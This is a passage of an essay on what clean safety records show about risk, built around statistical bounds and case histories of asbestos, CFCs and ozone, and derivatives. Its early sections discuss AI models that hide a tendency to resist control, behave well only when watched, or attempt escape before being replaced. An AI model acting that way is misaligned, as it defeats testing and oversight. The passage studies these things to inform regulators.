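After *n* independent trials without a bad event, the 95 percent upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/*n*. This is the simplest calculation, and the one used above for Utah's prescribing pilot. For the 944,179 commercial operations counted at Reagan National Airport before the 2025 collision, the bound is about 3.2 collisions per million operations. At that level of traffic, this allows for nearly one collision a year, so more than three years without one did not rule out that the airport was very dangerous. The 85 very close encounters in the same period were far more informative about the risk.

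For AI, the bound depends on what counts as a trial. A million harmless conversations give a bound of three in a million per conversation. But if the worry is that some models have a hidden tendency to resist control, which each model either has or lacks, then each model is one trial. If developers had released 30 independently trained models and none had turned out to have the tendency, up to about 10 percent of such models could still have it. Even this bound assumes that someone would have noticed the tendency in any model that had it.

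A second calculation estimates how many smaller events to expect before a large one. For many kinds of events, including earthquakes and wars, frequency falls with size roughly as a power law. The number of events of at least size *x* is then proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ, where the exponent *a* measures how quickly events become rarer as size increases. Events at least one hundredth the size of a disaster are therefore 100ᵃ times as common as events at least its full size. The table assumes that a disaster of the feared size happens once a century on average.

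| Exponent *a* | Events at least 1/100 as large, for each disaster | Average wait for one | Chance that the first one is already a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 year | 1% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 years | 10% |
| 0.25 | about 3 | about 32 years | about 32% |

With an exponent of 1, a regulator would have many smaller accidents to learn from, but if the exponent were 0.25 and events arrived at random, about 73 percent of decades would pass without any event at least a hundredth as large as the disaster. Nobody knows what the exponent would be for AI accidents, or whether they follow a power law at all. Estimating it requires a good record of AI accidents of different sizes, which we lack.

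The third calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose a regulator gives a 10 percent chance that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous. If it is safe, there is a 95 percent chance of hearing nothing alarming over some period, with the other 5 percent allowing for false alarms. Let *q* be the chance of hearing nothing if the system is dangerous. After a silent period, the probability of danger is

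0.10*q* / (0.10*q* + 0.90 × 0.95).

If a dangerous system would cause no incidents 60 percent of the time, the regulator's estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous falls only from 10 percent to about 6.6 percent. If it would cause none just 5 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 0.6 percent. The same record can therefore justify mild relief or near-complete confidence, depending on *q*. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the robot that steals paperclips implies a low *q*, because the defect in such a crude system would almost certainly show. People who fear concealed misbehaviour think *q* is high. Much of the dispute about AI's safety record is about the value of *q*, which the record cannot settle.

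An alarming incident would be much more informative than the absence of one when *q* is high. With *q* at 60 percent, such an incident would raise the probability of danger from 10 to about 47 percent. So a regulator can reasonably take an incident seriously without finding its absence very reassuring.

Quiet years also may not be independent evidence of safety. If a dangerous system had an independent 40 percent chance of revealing itself each year, and false alarms were independent too, five silent years would lower the probability that the system is dangerous from 10 to about 1.1 percent. But the silence may have one lasting cause, such as the system being unable so far to do the dangerous thing. In that case the later years add almost nothing, and the probability stays roughly what it was after the first year.

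### Where the methods break

Thresholds undermine the first two calculations. If a bridge collapses only under loads above 40 tonnes, ten thousand safe crossings by cars don't show whether it can hold a 50-tonne lorry. A bound of 3/*n* covers only trials like those already run. A model that lacks the skill to copy itself to an outside computer will never do so, however many people use it, but its clean record is no evidence about a successor that has the skill. Extrapolating a power law has the same problem, because events below a threshold may come from a different process from those above it.

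Measuring the right quantity gives warning of some thresholds. In a nuclear chain reaction, each fission causes *k* further fissions on average. While *k* is below 1, every chain dies out, and the average chain contains 1/(1 − *k*) fissions: 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Above 1, a chain can grow until something stops it. By measuring *k*, an engineer can see the limit coming before there are any explosions to count. This is a reason to measure the AI abilities that a catastrophe would require, as well as counting incidents, though it helps only if people know which abilities those are.

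The 3/*n* approximation doesn't work for a one-off event, such as the first time a company hands most of its research to an AI system. After one success in a single trial, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 95 percent, so the success rules out almost nothing. Nuclear analysts estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by combining the known rates of failures that happen often, such as pumps failing to start and generators tripping. Analysts could try something similar for AI by estimating separately whether a system has the necessary skills, the tendency to misuse them and the opportunity. But they would have to establish how those factors combine, and a more capable system might well be better at finding its own opportunities.

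Strategic behaviour is even harder to deal with. A pump behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching, so a thousand tests are good evidence of how it will perform in an emergency. A model that misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught could pass any number of tests, and the calculated bound would apply only to its behaviour under observation. In the Bayesian calculation, such a model pushes *q* towards 100 percent. If it also suppressed the minor errors that cause false alarms about safe systems, it would produce fewer alarms than a safe model, and an absence of alarms would raise the probability of danger slightly, from 10 to about 10.5 percent. This case is extreme, but it shows why the usual rule that more clean tests mean more safety depends on the system not changing its behaviour when tested.

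### Would weaker systems fail first?

There is a good argument that warnings will come anyway. AI systems vary in ability, and some would probably develop a tendency to evade control before they could do it well. People would notice their clumsy attempts, and developers could study the failures before building a system that might succeed. Because many companies train many models, at least one model is likely to try too early. A system that is about to be replaced may also have nothing to gain by waiting, so it might try even if its chances are poor.

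Suppose each attempt by an AI system succeeds with probability *s*, fails visibly with probability *v*, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The chance that a visible failure comes before the first success is *v*/(*v* + *s*). This chance is 98 percent for a clumsy system that succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts and fails visibly in 50 percent. It is 33 percent for a system that waits until it can succeed in 50 percent of its attempts, and that fails visibly in 25 percent.

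The argument assumes a period in which systems are capable enough to attempt recognisable misbehaviour but not capable enough to judge their chances or hide the result. The period must last long enough for people to respond, and the weak systems must resemble the strong ones closely enough that studying the weak ones helps with the strong ones. These assumptions seem fairly safe for crude misbehaviour, and the deception researchers have already caught fits part of the expected pattern. The assumptions are much less safe for a system that can recognise a bad opportunity and leave it alone, because the skill that makes its attempts likely to succeed also reduces the number that fail.

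People must also recognise a failed attempt as one, and some critics think this is the weakest part of the argument. An incompetent attempt to evade control tends to look silly, and since no harm follows, one observer can call it a narrow escape while another calls it a bug. The Davis-Besse event was open to both readings in 1977. A developer may then retrain the model until the odd behaviour stops. That could remove the cause or only the visible sign. If it removes only the sign, the developer has raised *q* and made any later absence of incidents less informative.

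Regulators don't have to wait for such attempts to happen by chance. In December 1977, operators at Davis-Besse tested the plant's two emergency feedwater pumps and found that neither worked, before an emergency required them. The NRC puts the associated chance of core damage at 3 percent, thirty times its figure for the stuck valve three months earlier. AI developers can likewise give a model staged opportunities to misbehave, including some that look easy to get away with. Misbehavior in such a test is strong evidence of a problem, but passing becomes weaker evidence of safety as the model gets better at telling staged opportunities from real ones.

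## Asbestos: harm that appears decades after exposure

A long record without harm is much less reassuring when the harm takes decades to appear. Asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral that splits into fine fibres, is a well-documented case. People who inhale the fibres may develop lung cancer, asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. The latency, or time between exposure and the appearance of harm, is 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and averages about 40 years for mesothelioma. These figures come from *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in a European Environment Agency study of early warnings.

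Britain banned asbestos in 1999 but still has around 5,000 asbestos-related deaths a year. UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026) takes that figure from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Mesothelioma alone killed 2,146 people in 2024. Forbes Solicitors' *HSE publishes latest work-related fatal injury and mesothelioma death statistics* gives HSE's average for 2011 to 2020 as 2,508 mesothelioma deaths a year.

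British officials had written warnings about asbestos a century before the ban, even though workers felt well for years while their lungs deteriorated.

### Thirty years of warnings, four years of rule-making

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers. A colleague had put the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Deane explained that such dangers are hard to prove because every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive in it. Only a comparison of death rates would be convincing, and inspectors had no time to compile one.

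A year later the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said ten people worked in his room when he started and the other nine had died at about 30. Murray told a government inquiry about the case in 1906, but added that factories were now taking considerable trouble to control the dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the nine. In the same year a French factory inspector reported some 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, and officials largely ignored him too.

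British inspectors looked into asbestos again in 1910 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act on. By 1918, American and Canadian insurance companies were refusing to cover asbestos workers. An insurer can turn down a customer on suspicion alone, but the inspectors wanted firmer proof before imposing costs on an industry.

Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale, died in 1924. Her doctor had diagnosed "asbestos poisoning" and said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. A pathologist told the inquest that asbestos had scarred her lungs and killed her, but she also had tuberculosis, so the cause remained open to argument. Most of what her doctor knew had not reached the government's Factory Department, which could have acted on it. Before 1928 the department knew of only two deaths that experts had linked to asbestos, according to Merewether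 and Price's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930).

In February 1928 Glasgow's medical officer told the department about an asbestos worker in hospital with scarred lungs. This time doctors could rule out tuberculosis and other dusts. The medical inspector Edward Merewether started an inquiry the next month and went on to examine 363 asbestos workers.

| Years in the industry | Workers examined | Workers with asbestosis | Share |
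|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 to 9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10 to 14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15 to 19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |

A representative sample of workers would have made the trade look far safer. Among 775 workers in several of the factories, 62 percent had been in the industry for less than five years and only 17 for 20 years or more, so Merewether chose long-serving workers. Even so, he examined almost nobody who was off work, though he learned of former workers with chest complaints who were at home or in sanatoria.

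The government then acted quickly. It published the report in March 1930. Inspectors met manufacturers that July and trade unions a year later. The world's first asbestos dust regulations took effect on 1 March 1932, four years after the Glasgow case.

### How latency defeats feedback

Suppose the use of a material doubles every ten years and the disease it causes takes thirty years to appear. Cumulative use then also doubles every ten years, so the total thirty years ago was one eighth of today's. The other seven eighths of all exposure is too recent to have made anyone ill. For a latency *L* and a doubling time *D*, that share is 1 − 1/2^(*L*/*D*).

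If everyone stopped using the material today, seven more people would eventually fall ill for every one who already had. New cases would keep rising for thirty years, to eight times the current annual number. A regulator who compared this year's cases with this year's use would underestimate the danger by a factor of eight.

British figures suggest that this example is realistic. *Too little, too late* (Bartrip 1998) reports that asbestos imports were more than 600 percent higher in 1957 than in 1931, a doubling about every nine years. If exposure grew in step with imports and mesothelioma always took 40 years to appear, about 95 percent of the exposure up to 1957 was too recent to have caused the disease by then. Real latencies vary, so some cases appeared sooner, but doctors could learn from only a small part of the eventual toll.

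Latency also weakens the 3/*n* rule for clean records. If only one eighth of *n* trials are old enough for harm to have appeared, the upper bound on the rate is 24/*n*. The share of harm still hidden depends on the ratio of latency to doubling time, so rapid growth can hide even harms that appear fairly quickly. If use of an AI system doubled every year, a harm that took three years to appear would be as well hidden as the thirty-year disease in this example.

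By the time asbestos workers fall ill, their factories have usually reduced the dust levels that harmed them, and managers can say that the present levels are safe. Nobody can check that claim for another 20 to 40 years, a gap that Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Murray gave the inquiry such an assurance in 1906. In 1965 researchers studying Turner Brothers workers suggested that the hazard might have been "completely eliminated".

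Healthy survivors also made asbestos seem safer than it was. When David Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party. Those who had died of asbestos disease were not there to be counted, a problem Deane had warned about in 1898.

### Cancer and the long wait for a ban

The 1931 regulations rested on Merewether's view that little danger remained once dust fell below the level found in spinning rooms. He expected asbestosis to decline greatly within about a decade. The rules covered factories but not work on board ships, where men handled asbestos insulation. Enforcement was weak, with only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

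Doctors in several countries began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s, and Germany started compensating victims in 1943. In Britain, Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its Rochdale workers in 1953. He found that people with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955. The government took another 30 years to compensate people for such cancers, and then only if they also had asbestosis. Part of the delay was innocent, because smoking was making lung cancer common and harder to attribute to asbestos.

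Doll also found that the risk had fallen among workers who had spent fewer years in pre-1933 conditions. This was encouraging, but workers who started after the new rules had at most about 20 years of exposure when the study began, which was too short to tell how many of them would get cancer.

The link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a rare cancer, was a surprise. In the 1950s a South African doctor noticed a cluster of cases in a mining district and sent samples to the pathologist J. C. Wagner. They traced the histories of 47 patients and found that all but two had earlier contact with asbestos, some only from playing on mine waste as children. Wagner and his colleagues published the findings in 1960, and it turned out that a few months of exposure could cause the disease. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause.

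Yet Britain's next regulations, in 1969, set a dust limit that took no account of cancer. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that limit. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, had argued in 1967 that a total ban would be "ludicrous" because asbestos saved more lives than it could endanger. Asbestos did prevent fires, but substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and industry cartels had tried to slow their adoption. France banned asbestos in 1997, Britain followed in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do so.

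### The charge of hindsight

Gee and Greenberg believe that governments could have surveyed asbestos workers' health soon after the first warnings, which would have strengthened the case for controlling dust. They quote Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that opportunities for discovery and prevention "were badly missed".

Bartrip, answering earlier work by Greenberg and others, argues that historians have made faint early warnings look strong by collecting scattered remarks. The asbestos passage in one annual inspectors' report took up fewer than six lines of 536 pages, and several standard books on occupational disease did not mention asbestos. The 1921 census counted only 3,762 people in the industry, and some other industrial materials appeared to be killing more workers. Legge was looking back "in the light of present knowledge", and in 1931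 he had praised his old department for its speed.

Bartrip is largely right about the years before the First World War, when inspectors responsible for many dusty trades had no strong reason to put asbestos first. But officials did not need hindsight to follow up a claim that nine people from one workroom had died young. Bartrip also points out that nobody accused the government of delay at the time. That is weak evidence, because sick workers left the industry and doctors easily mistook their disease for tuberculosis.

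Bartrip's defence of the 1931 rules is less convincing. Inspectors recorded 18 asbestosis deaths in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, while asbestos imports had grown about sevenfold. Bartrip concludes that the industry had become safer for its size, and better ventilation probably did help. But most people who died in 1957 had inhaled the dust many years earlier, so their deaths should be compared with imports from those years. If imports grew mainly after the Second World War, the improvement was smaller than it looks. The comparison also leaves out deaths from asbestos-related cancer.

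Until 1928, officials had signs that asbestos was harmful, but their main problem was that they could not confidently distinguish asbestosis from other lung diseases. Mesothelioma went undetected for longer because it is rare and takes decades to appear. Clear warnings can fairly be called scarce in those periods. From 1930 for asbestosis, and from about 1964 for mesothelioma, the responsible institutions knew both the harm and its cause. They still acted late because enforcement was weak, the industry pressured them, and they demanded so much proof before restricting a useful product.

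The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993 and expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. According to a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of them. Greenpeace was campaigning on the issue, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, a ban could still have spared nearly two thirds of the victims after experts had agreed on the cause.

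### The American bans of 1989 and 2024

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on asbestos restrictions in 1979. Its panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 the agency banned most asbestos products. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

Manufacturers sued, and Judge Smith (1991), writing for the federal appeals court in New Orleans in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, sent the rule back to the agency. The law required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy, so it could impose a ban only after showing that every milder option was inadequate. EPA had not calculated how many lives those options would save. Some of the court's other objections were also reasonable. EPA had refused to weigh the dangers of substitutes, some of which were carcinogens, and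 its ban on asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million for each life saved.

The long delay between exposure and cancer had distorted EPA's estimate of the ban's benefits. The agency counted only the lives the ban would save in the next 13 years, although most of the cancers it would prevent were further off. It then argued that the uncounted later lives justified the cost. Smith replied that EPA could not choose a short period and then rely on benefits that fell outside it. He also wanted the agency to discount benefits from the date of injury rather than the date of exposure. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a death prevented 40 years from now counts as about 0.3 of a death prevented today, and at 7 percent it counts as less than 0.07.

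After the ruling, the ban covered only new uses of asbestos and a few products, including flooring felt and some kinds of paper, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out*. The ruling also led the agency to stop using this power to prohibit other chemicals, as Rothschild (2024) recounts. France's ban faced a lighter burden of proof. When Canada challenged it at the World Trade Organization, the appeal body ruled in 2001 that a government need not quantify a risk and may rely on a respected minority of scientists.

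Congress has since changed the American law, and EPA now decides without considering costs whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) bans the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type still used in the United States. By then, American consumption of raw asbestos was less than 0.1 percent of its peak in the early 1970s. Eight chlorine plants still relied on it, and some have up to 12 years to convert. EPA valued the cancers the rule would prevent at only about $6,000 a year, counting only those it could quantify.

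The 2024 ban is in force, but no court has approved its substance. EPA dropped a plan to reconsider it in July 2025 (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). On 19 November 2026, the same appeals court dismissed every challenge to the rule because none of the challengers had shown standing, the concrete injury that gives someone a right to sue (Judge Engelhardt 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*). Two months earlier, the court had struck down EPA's similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*).

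Some challengers wanted a wider ban, including a firefighters' union that cited federal data showing that firefighters get mesothelioma at twice the rate of the general population. According to Gelman, the court dismissed the union's claim of increased risk as vague conjecture because the harm was not "certainly impending". That test is very hard to meet for someone whose cancer may be 40 years away.

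## Ozone depletion: a danger known first from theory

Inspectors began writing about asbestos when workers were already ill, but the first warning about the ozone layer came from a calculation, years before anyone measured any damage. Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, the layer of air that starts about 10 to 15 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 two chemists calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of widely used industrial gases, would gradually destroy this ozone. Thirteen years later, governments agreed to cut CFC production in a treaty called the Montreal Protocol. The case is probably the best evidence that institutions can act on a danger before it hurts anyone, though it is less clear-cut than it first looks.

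### How CFCs destroy ozone

Almost nothing near the ground reacts with CFCs, so they survive long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen. In the second, a single oxygen atom frees the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can repeat the cycle many thousands of times before another reaction binds it into a harmless compound.

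CFCs are inert, which lets them reach the stratosphere and was also their selling point. Chemists first made them in 1928, and they replaced poisonous refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents. Releases of the two most common CFCs grew from almost nothing in the 1950s to more than 700,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s, according to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, a history on the website of NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. No safety test in a kitchen or factory would have revealed the danger to the ozone layer. In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had detected a CFC in the air over the open Atlantic, wrote that such traces posed no conceivable hazard.

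CFCs also leave the air very slowly. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) gives average lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two main types. If emissions stopped, about 61 percent of the CFC-12 would remain after 50 years, since the share of a gas left after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is its average lifetime.

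This makes it dangerous to wait for visible damage. If emissions have long grown at a steady rate *g*, the amount the atmosphere removes each year equals only 1/(1 + *gτ*) of that year's emissions. For CFC-12, with emissions growing 10 percent a year, that fraction is about 9 percent, so emissions would have to fall by about 91 percent just to stop the concentration from rising. If a regulator only froze emissions when damage appeared, the damage would keep getting worse for decades.

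### The first restrictions

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their calculation in June 1974, but few people outside the field reacted until the two chemists presented it at a meeting of the American Chemical Society later that year and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. They argued that the possible harm was severe enough to justify acting early. Consumers began to boycott spray cans.

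The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, four years after the prediction, when no one had measured any loss of ozone. EPA issued its part of the ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the same law it later used for its asbestos ban, most of which a court overturned. In 1977 Congress had also told EPA to control anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and so endanger public health. That test is much easier to meet than OSHA's, which requires the agency to find a "significant risk" before it limits a workplace dust.

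The ban was also cheap. Willi and colleagues report that cosmetic and convenience sprays made up about 58 percent of CFC sales in 1976, and companies could switch to other propellants, pumps or roll-on sticks. Canada and a few Nordic countries took similar steps. The European Community did less. In 1980 it capped its capacity to produce the two main CFCs and required aerosol use to fall 30 percent from its 1976 level by the end of 1981, but most of that cut had already happened.

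Growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents then offset the cuts in aerosols. Meanwhile, new research made the threat look less urgent, and an official who saw no hurry in 1984 could have cited the best science available. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the world's ozone. As chemists remeasured the reaction rates, the Academy lowered its estimate to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

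### The hole that theory missed

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley was falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. A hundred units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.

| | What theory predicted | What happened over Antarctica |
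|---|---|---|
| Place | Worldwide, mostly in the upper stratosphere | One region, in the lower stratosphere |
| When people would notice | Around the middle of the 21st century | Early 1980s |
| Size of the loss | A few percent of all ozone, by the 1984 estimate | About a third of the ozone overhead each October |
| Chemistry | Reactions between gases | Reactions on cloud particles, then between gases |

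The chemists had not accounted for clouds in the stratosphere. These clouds are normally rare, but they form in the Antarctic winter, when a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air. Reactions on the cloud particles turn harmless chlorine compounds back into reactive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone within weeks.

Molina and Rowland were therefore right about the cause and the kind of damage, but nobody correctly calculated where the ozone loss would appear, how fast it would happen or how large it would be. A regulator who accepted their theory and waited for the predicted loss to appear would have expected decades more time than there was. Theories about other dangers known mainly from argument may likewise be good enough to justify precautions but not precise enough to predict the first sign of trouble. The Halley readings were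 so useful partly because the station had measured ozone routinely since the 1950s, long before anyone had a theory about CFCs to test.

Others had seen the low values too. In 1984 Shigeru Chubachi of the Japan Meteorological Agency told a conference that ozone at Japan's Syowa station had dropped to about 200 units on many days in the spring of 1982. NOAA notes that scientists recognised the full significance of his data only after the British paper appeared.

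NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite recorded the ozone hole, but the program that processed its data flagged values below 180 units as probable errors because its designers considered values that low implausible. The program kept the flagged readings, contrary to a popular story that it threw them away. By the NASA team's own later account, they noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica in 1984 and checked them against data from the American station at the South Pole. That station was reporting normal ozone because of a measurement mistake, so the satellite readings seemed to be wrong. In 1986 the team published satellite maps confirming the hole.

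### If governments had acted in 1975

Willi and colleagues modelled what would have happened if the whole world had started replacing CFCs as soon as the warning came out. They assumed that aerosol use of the two main CFCs fell by 97 percent in 1975, that better servicing reduced leaks from refrigerators and air conditioners, and that a less harmful gas, HCFC-22, took over some cooling uses from 1980. They left other ozone-destroying chemicals, such as fire-extinguishing halons, unchanged. They compared this history with the real one using a standard index of the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone. The index gives bromine more weight because each bromine atom does more damage.

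| | Effect of starting in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Peak chlorine index, mid-latitudes | About 20% lower, close to the actual level of 1987 |
| Return of that index to its 1980 level | About 20 years sooner |
| Peak chlorine index, polar regions | About 30% lower, close to the actual level of 1985 |
| End of the Antarctic hole | About 25 years sooner |
| Greenhouse gases avoided, 1975 to 2000 | Equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide |

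Even this response would not have prevented the hole. A discernible hole forms once the index reaches only about 2,000 parts per trillion, and CFCs released before 1974 had already raised it much of the way there. Starting in 1975 would have made the hole smaller and shallower. So the earliest warning came too late to avoid the worst regional damage, though acting on it could have shortened that damage by a quarter of a century.

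Some of the assumptions are optimistic. In the model, for instance, all use of the solvent CFC-113 ends in 1975, but it was not until 1988 that the telephone company AT&T announced a cleaning fluid that could replace half of its own use. This barely affects the result, because CFC-113 was a small contributor. The largest assumed cut, in aerosols, is also the most credible, since North America had made it by 1978. The model cannot show whether the rest of the world would have followed at once, because that is a political question.

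Willi and colleagues do not estimate the cost of the earlier phase-out, remarking only that few consumers noticed the eventual switch. The EPA later valued the treaty's health benefits to Americans between 1990 and 2165 at about $4.2 trillion, including about 1.6 million avoided deaths from skin cancer. But nobody could have credibly compared costs and benefits in the 1970s, because nobody knew which substitutes would work. The researchers therefore do not call the actual delay unreasonable. Their finding is still awkward for any procedure that requires such a comparison first, because most of the information about costs arrived after governments had decided to act.

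### Did governments act on theory or on a shock?

Governments began negotiating before they knew about the hole. They signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation on ozone, in March 1985, two months before the British paper appeared. The convention required no cuts, but the Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, froze CFC consumption and then required industrial countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s.

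By then everyone in the negotiations had heard of the hole, but scientists had not settled its cause, and some suspected natural changes in winds or solar activity. Expeditions in 1986 had found reactive chlorine in the region. The most persuasive evidence came from a NASA aircraft that flew into the hole in August and September 1987. As it crossed the edge, its instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, and by mid-September ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose. NASA announced the results about two weeks after delegates adopted the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the delegates had deliberately not discussed the hole because nobody could yet explain it.

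His account supports the view that institutions acted on theory, and they did so before anyone could identify a person injured by ozone loss. But delegates and voters still knew about the ozone hole, even though it was left off the agenda. For most of the decade between the aerosol bans and 1985, governments had done little more about CFCs, while the official forecasts grew milder. It is hard to believe that they would have agreed in 1987 to halve consumption if scientists had found nothing unusual at Halley.

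Countries made their firmest commitments after the proof. In March 1989, ministers in Brussels accepted that the world should phase out the listed CFCs and halons completely, and in 1990 the treaty's members set a deadline of 2000. On theory alone, some countries had given up an inessential use of CFCs that had ready substitutes, but few had restricted refrigeration.

Farman (1990), in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". The hole happened to open over a nearly empty continent, decades before anyone expected a noticeable loss elsewhere, and it was too large to mistake for noise. It served as a warning of the feared global loss, which had the same underlying cause. Farman added that nobody had been harmed, but it was too early to know that, because skin cancer can take decades to develop after exposure.

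### What made the treaty possible

CFCs were unusually easy to regulate. A few chemical companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market. Developing countries accounted for less than 5 percent of use in the mid-1970s, so a deal among rich countries could cover nearly all use at first. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

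Substitutes already existed for the largest use of CFCs, and regulation brought more to market. In the 1970s DuPont and others had tested HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in car air conditioners, but nobody produced it commercially until after the treaty. Once governments had committed themselves, companies moved fast. In May 1988 American makers of food packaging agreed to stop using CFC-12 within a year. In January 1989 carmakers and others announced recycling equipment that halved emissions from servicing air conditioners. If a regulator had asked industry in 1975 whether it could manage without CFCs, the answer would have been too pessimistic.

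Negotiators also had a quantity they could measure and limit. Chemists rate each gas by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. HCFC-22 has a rating of 0.03, so 33 tonnes of it do about as much damage as one tonne of CFC-11. The treaty caps a total weighted by these ratings, which lets each country choose which gases to cut. Because the gases mix through the atmosphere, scientists can also check countries' reports against measurements of the air. In November 2026 the treaty's Ozone Secretariat reported that members were still discussing a gap between declared and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas the treaty now covers. The members asked for more scientific analysis but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

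The treaty's members have tightened it repeatedly as the science improved, so it did not have to be right the first time. A fund helps developing countries pay for the changes. The members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over.

AI regulators have some of these advantages. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, much as a few companies made most CFCs. But there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, let alone one that outsiders could check without the developer's help. Households also lost very little by giving up CFC hairspray, while a country that gives up a powerful AI system may find no substitute that does the same job more safely.

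### Recovery

Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly because these substances stay in it for so long. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, reports that the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to its level before the hole appeared. The official scientific assessment of 2022 projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

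The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, and WMO (2026) put its greatest ozone deficit at more than 25 percent below the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and quotes an estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. The agency still expects recovery later this century. But Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research warning that space debris and rising emissions from factories that use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

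## Financial derivatives: many approved decisions that added up to a crisis

The Montreal Protocol caps a weighted total of ozone-destroying gases, so its members can see what their separate decisions add up to. Financial regulators kept no such total for derivatives before the 2008 crisis. Companies signed millions of these contracts, many of them useful to both sides, and officials considered more than once whether the market needed new rules and decided each time that it did not.

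### How a credit default swap works

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, a currency or a bond. Some derivatives trade on exchanges, but this section is about over-the-counter derivatives, which are private agreements between two parties. Companies use them to protect themselves against price changes or to bet on those changes.

A credit default swap protects a lender if a borrower fails to repay. Suppose a pension fund has lent a builder $10 million. The fund pays a dealer $100,000 a year, and the dealer promises to cover the loss if the builder defaults. That price is fair if the chance of default is 1 percent a year and the fund would lose the whole loan.

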